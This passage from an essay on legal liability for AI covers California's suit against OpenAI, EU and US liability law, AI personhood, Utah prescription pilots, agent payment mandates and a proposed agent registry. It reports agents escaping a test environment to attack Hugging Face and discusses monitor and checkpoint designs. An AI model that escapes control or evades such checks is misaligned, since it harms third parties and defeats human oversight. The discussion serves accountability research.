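Foreseeability is prominent in California's own suit against OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on the company's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted two and a half days. *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the state's figures of 700 agents and 17,600 actions. The state sued on 16 November. Its complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* (California Attorney General's Office), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It alleges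 that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks, learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, and wants a court order and civil penalties. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the state's claims were still allegations.

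The complaint names no AI agent as a defendant. Its "Does 1–100" are standard placeholders for people or companies the plaintiff hasn't yet identified. The state writes of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had carried it out, and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. This is an effective way to argue a lawsuit, but it doesn't settle what happened inside the test environment. A company can be responsible for an attack because its systems pursued something that nobody at the company wanted.

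The suit wouldn't necessarily compensate Hugging Face, because civil penalties go to the public. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on public safety. That suit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026).

The European Union has chosen strict liability for a narrower set of harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its effects, a judge can presume them if they are likely enough. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control, and a judge must consider a system's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Member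 states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules apply to products put on the market after that date.

The judges in Hangzhou took the opposite view, that generative AI is a service and not a product, because it has no stable quality that anyone could inspect. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt. A patient who ends up in hospital because an assistant failed to remind her to take her heart medicine may have a claim, but the woman who missed a phone call almost certainly doesn't. The European Commission proposed a second directive, on liability for AI systems more generally, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe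 Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

The US Congress has drafted several AI liability bills but passed none. The CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would have given AI companies a duty of care but overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

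Three members of the House, one of them a Republican, published an outline of the newer SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and by early December it was a discussion draft. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that people's safety should never depend "on a company's promise". The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading AI companies, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states adopt stronger rules. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among the strongest proposals so far.

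### Legal personhood

Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also excludes animals and the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from recognising the personhood of AI systems, plants, bodies of water or the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, stop them from owning property or managing companies, and place responsibility for any harm on people.

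In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which could then have to pay for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might use the status to escape liability, and the Parliament later rejected the idea. Legislators have some reason to worry about such a status, because a company could try to avoid liability by setting up an AI person with £100 in the bank and letting it take all the risks.

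The case for a limited legal capacity is better than this history suggests, because a legal system can grant a few powers without the rest. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue that agency law handles capable software better than treating it as a tool does. A minor, for instance, can act as an agent and bind an adult principal to a contract that the minor could not be held to personally. Giving software the same power would not impose any obligations on it, but would let judges apply the rules on apparent authority openly instead of asking what a programmer had in mind years before. The solution is tidy, though UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions seems to provide most of the benefit without giving software this power.

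In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein suggest that people and AI systems with goals of their own might each have reason to strike first, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither could trust the other to hold back. If AI systems could own property and enforce contracts, both sides would expect to gain more from continuing to trade than from conflict. An AI system could then be a creditor as well as a debtor. The argument assumes that these systems want things money can buy, and that courts would enforce contracts against people who had come to fear them. The proposal would also do little to restrain a system that would gain more from one large theft than from years of trading.

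The need for an AI system to have legal capacity is clearest when no person or company is left to sue. Leibo and colleagues, who treat personhood as a bundle of obligations, describe such a case, in which a self-funding system outlives its owner. The depot's chatbot has a solvent owner, so legal capacity would do very little except give that owner a new excuse to avoid liability.

### Paying and owing

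The Hangzhou judges' first reason for dismissing Liang's claim was that the law doesn't list AI among persons. That was enough to decide the case, and it would have held even if the chatbot had met every condition for promising that philosophers have proposed. Legislatures write such lists and can change them. Ohio's bill goes further by declaring that AI systems are not sentient, but legislation can't change whether they are.

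Law and morality often differ on who can owe what. A ten-year-old who borrows a friend's bicycle and promises to return it on Saturday is morally obliged to do so, although a court would not hold her to most contracts. A ship can be held liable in court, although it has never made a promise. No court would let Liang collect from a chatbot, but that is poor evidence about whether a chatbot could ever morally owe him something, as would be a future statute that let him collect.

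The practical answer for the woman with the phone call depends on what she was using. If she paid for a reminder service and its assistant told her "I've set a reminder for nine" when it hadn't, her position is something like Moffatt's, because the company's software made a false statement about the company's own service. If a general-purpose chatbot promised to remind her but had no means of doing so, the company would point to its notices about errors, as the one in Hangzhou did. In either case she would have to show what loss the missed call had caused her.

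Even if she won, the judgment would name the company, not the manager who decided to release an assistant without a scheduler or the engineer who could have noticed that it was promising reminders anyway.

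## How organisations keep a person answerable

A judgment against a company doesn't determine which of its people must explain what went wrong and stop it happening again. Many organisations try to settle this before they use a machine's output. They have a named person sign for it, or write a mandate that limits what the machine may do. They also keep records connecting each output to a principal, and give people with complaints a way to reach a human.

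### Signing for a machine's work

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers had listed it as a co-author on several papers, including an editorial in a nursing journal. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, already expected authors to contribute substantially, draft or revise the text, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. In May 2023 it added that nobody should list a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, had pointed out in February that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest either.

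A language model can contribute substantially and write the text, so the rule isn't based on a low opinion of its work. The rule matters most after publication, when a reader finds an impossible number in a table and somebody has to investigate. The editors don't expect each author to have checked everything. A clinician may refer a question about the statistics to the colleague who did them. If a chatbot did them, she has no such colleague and must be able to answer the question herself or find someone who can.

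### From approving to sampling

Checking every output is slow, and a pilot in Utah reduces the checking in stages. Since October 2026 the state has let Nolla Health's AI system write new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

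In the first stage, the physician adopts the machine's draft as her own act, as a journal's author does. From the 101st patient, she sees the prescription only after the system has issued it, so she can correct a mistake but can't prevent it. After the 500th, most patients will get a prescription that no physician has seen, and the company is the obvious party to answer for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for the company for twelve months. It disclaims any state endorsement and leaves patients who suffer physical harm free to use any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

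An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 per cent after that, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Sampling of this kind finds common faults much better than rare ones. If 5 renewals in 1,000 are wrong and physicians check a random tenth, the chance that they see none of the five is about

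0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

In an April letter, members of the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state approved the acne pilot in October anyway. According to Dinsmore, the main legal worry is that a machine would be doing what only licensed professionals may do. A licence keeps a physician answerable partly because she can lose it. If no physician has seen a prescription, it is unclear whose licence would be at risk.

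### Signed mandates for purchases

A principal can also set limits in advance. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. Suppose a man wants two concert tickets the moment they go on sale, for at most £150 in total. As Google first described the system, the purchase would go like this:

1. He signs an "intent mandate" with a cryptographic key. It states what the agent may buy, the price limit and how long the permission lasts.
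2. When the tickets appear, the agent produces a "cart mandate" listing the exact tickets and price. If he were at his screen he would sign this too, but here the agent relies on the first mandate.
3. The payment refers back to the mandates, so the seller and the bank can check that he authorised it.

If the agent pays £400 when its mandate sets a lower limit, it has clearly exceeded its authority. If it pays £140 for a concert in the wrong city because the signer forgot to name the city, the purchase fits the mandate and he will probably have to bear the loss. A mandate therefore makes the signer answerable for what he left out as well as what he put in. That seems fair when he wrote the limits himself, but less fair when he tapped "agree" on a form the seller had written, and the signature would not show which he had done.

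### Reaching a person

GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces a California law on customer service chatbots that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not pass a chatbot off as human, and they must let customers ask for a person during business hours. The business must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep her total waiting time under an hour. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

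Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a business meets the good-faith standard by adopting commercially reasonable procedures designed to comply. The law exempts hospitals' healthcare communications. It also seems to exempt services with a free version, which would include many of the chatbots that people ask for reminders.

The employee who handles a complaint may have no power to resolve it. Jake Moffatt reached an Air Canada employee and still had to go to a tribunal to get his money. Complaining to an employee helps only if that employee can grant a refund or pass the case to a colleague who can.

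Software companies are already building the handoff from chatbot to human into their products. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, one of these companies, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This removes one cost of handing a customer over, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to design chatbots that rarely need to do so.

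### Registering every agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more ambitious system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would tie each AI agent to a person or company before the agent could do business. A café that used an agent to order coffee beans would go through these steps:

1. The café enters the agent in an independent registry, which links it to the café as the responsible legal person. The entry includes a cryptographic commitment, roughly a fingerprint, to the system's identity and state.
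2. The café signs machine-readable rules stating, for example, that the agent may spend £500 a week and may not copy itself.
3. Before each order, a checkpoint that the agent can't bypass confirms that this is the registered system and compares the order with the rules. It can allow the order, refuse it, send it elsewhere for a decision, or refer it to a named person.
4. The roaster's software checks the agent's credential and refuses to deal with an unregistered agent.
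5. If the agent breaks a rule, changes through an unauthorised update or makes an unregistered copy, it can lose its authority. The café can also withdraw that authority itself. Any further agents that it has created lose theirs at the same time.

The architecture attributes the agent's acts to the café "while the binding verifies", that is, while the running system still matches its registry entry. If somebody alters the model without notifying the registry, the match fails and the roaster can refuse the order. This protects the roaster, but it should not excuse the café for what the altered agent does in the meantime, since careless owners would then be better off than careful ones. Ordinary liability law would have to cover those acts.

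Withdrawing authority also takes time to have its full effect. Suppose the café withdraws its agent's authority at noon, but the notice is delayed and the agent's credential lasts until one o'clock. The roaster may accept an order at half past twelve in good faith, and the café may well have to pay for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* recognises this problem and relies on fast notices and expiring credentials to limit it.

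Rules written in advance also leave things out. An agent could keep within its budget, deal only with approved firms and still mislead customers about prices. The proposal therefore adds further safeguards, including a second AI system that compares each act with a standard in plain language. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of unlawful acts, all three will miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

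or one in a thousand. But if they run on the same model and share its blind spots, they may all miss the same 10 per cent, which is why the proposal spreads them over different models and organisations.

The architecture is still a design, and it is unclear how well it would work in practice. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer can choose not to register it, and then the only protection is that registered businesses refuse to deal with it. Their refusal would hamper an agent that needs a bank account much more than one that sends threats.

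### Certificates of entitlement

A register can identify who stands behind a statement without giving anyone grounds to believe it. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes a way to provide those grounds. When much is at stake, as in politics or health, an AI system would give a flat yes or no only with a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Without one, it would answer "Undetermined". Jülich adapts the idea from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought nobody may assert that something exists without a construction that produces it.

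A certificate contains the claim, the evidence that establishes it, the assumptions and sources, and the dates of the records and of the system's configuration. Rules must also specify who can ask for a re-examination, what they can challenge and how a successful challenge changes the answer.

Jülich imagines citizens asking a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt in awarding oil leases. An official standard, which the chatbot can't alter, divides the claim into conditions. One condition is that the secretary received at least $500,000. If the records place the value received between ℓ and u, this condition is established when ℓ ≥ $500,000, refuted when u < $500,000, and open otherwise.

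| Condition | When the rumours start | After a congressional report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He held office and awarded the leases | Established | Established |
| He received the benefit | Open | Established |
| The lease terms were favourable | Open | Established |
| The benefit was worth at least $500,000 | Open ($300,000 to $800,000) | Established ($760,000 to $840,000) |
| He gave the terms in exchange for the benefit | Open | Established by the committee's finding |
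| **Answer** | **Undetermined** | **Yes** |

A certified "no" would have to rule out every way he could have met the standard, including transfers nobody has heard of yet, so a lack of evidence would not be enough. Jülich also proves that a system that always gave a properly certified yes or no would be a procedure for deciding every case put to it. Where no such procedure exists, designers must allow a third answer, narrow the questions or let the system give some verdicts without adequate grounds.

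The third answer, "Undetermined", also has drawbacks. If it stays beside a politician's name for years, people may take it as a hint of guilt. Jülich suggests also testing narrower allegations that evidence can refute, such as one about a particular payment. A benefits office that has to decide a claim by Friday can't leave it undetermined, so it needs a separate rule about what to do.

A corrupt committee could also issue a finding that met every formal requirement. But a citizen who accepts the finding can still ask who chose $500,000 and why, and Jülich leaves it to the institutions that set the figure to defend it. His certificate supplies entitlement to the answer but doesn't commit anyone to it. The registry commits someone but doesn't supply entitlement, so an organisation would need something like both.

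### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias doubted that arrangements like these could always identify the right person to hold responsible. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns may follow rules that nobody wrote and that its makers and operators can't predict. If nobody has enough control over such a machine, nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does, and society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for their actions. The argument still applies to chatbots because, although their weights don't usually change in use, their developers can't predict every reply.

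One reply is that people can be answerable for a system's act without having predicted that particular act. If a company knows that its assistant sometimes promises reminders it can't send, the company can be held answerable for releasing it, even without knowing which customer would miss a call. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a similar point about negligence, where it is usually enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable. This closes much of the responsibility gap for known faults, but less of it for faults that careful testing would not have found.

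Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), replied that self-driving cars and similar machines act under people who set their goals, supervise them and can change or stop them, so responsibility belongs mainly to those people. For military robots, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggested that a person of sufficient rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine did. This resembles an author's signature, and it works best when the person could have refused to deploy the machine. An employee who signs to keep her job accepts the blame without gaining any control.

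In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in people's ability to explain a decision or their duty to prevent harm. An organisation can always appoint someone to explain what happened and repair the harm, even after an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described the opposite failure, in which an organisation blames a person too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who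 had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, had to work out what was happening.

A 2018 crash in Arizona is less clear-cut. A test car driven by Uber's software killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators concluded that the driver was distracted by her phone and could probably have avoided the crash. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop their attention drifting while the software drove. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She did have some control, but her share of the blame doesn't reduce what Uber's managers had to answer for.

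Review procedures can create crumple zones too. An official who must approve 600 outputs in a seven-hour day has 42 seconds for each. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording every approval against a named person, so that careless approvals can be traced. On its own, that would make the official easier to blame without giving her more time. It would help her more if the system narrowed what the agent may do or required a second approver when too many cases reached her, which the paper also proposes. An organisation could also plant known errors among the cases. If reviewers miss most of them, their signatures are poor evidence that anyone judged the output, and the manager who set the pace should answer for it.

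### Many agents, or no principal

Suppose a woman gives her assistant £300 for a weekend trip, and it hands the job to three other agents, each with a £300 limit. Together they can spend £900 without any agent exceeding its mandate. The registry's rules could prevent this by capping the group's total spending, and every purchase would still trace back to one responsible party.

Keeping a person answerable is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose a shop's agent shortens Ruth's address, a courier's agent guesses the missing part, and the depot's agent marks her parcel as delivered. Perhaps none of these steps alone would have lost the parcel. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that its records would identify the responsible parties in such a case but not establish what each had caused. Ruth shouldn't have to work that out. If the shop sold her the goods, it can answer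 to her first and recover its costs from the others under their contracts.

An agent may also have no principal. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes the principal, who holds a revocable mandate over an agent, from the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. If a customer cancels her mandate but the company running the agent leaves it on, responsibility passes to the company as its owner. Ferreira therefore wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who has an effective way to stop it.

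This rule is not enough on its own in the case that worries Leibo and colleagues, where a system keeps paying for its own servers after its owner dies. The owner's estate could take over as owner until the executor sold the system or shut it down, much as estates already deal with a dead person's business. A customer who had paid for a year of reminders could then claim a refund from the estate. If the owner was anonymous, the company renting out the servers could still switch the system off, but the customer would have nobody to ask for a refund.
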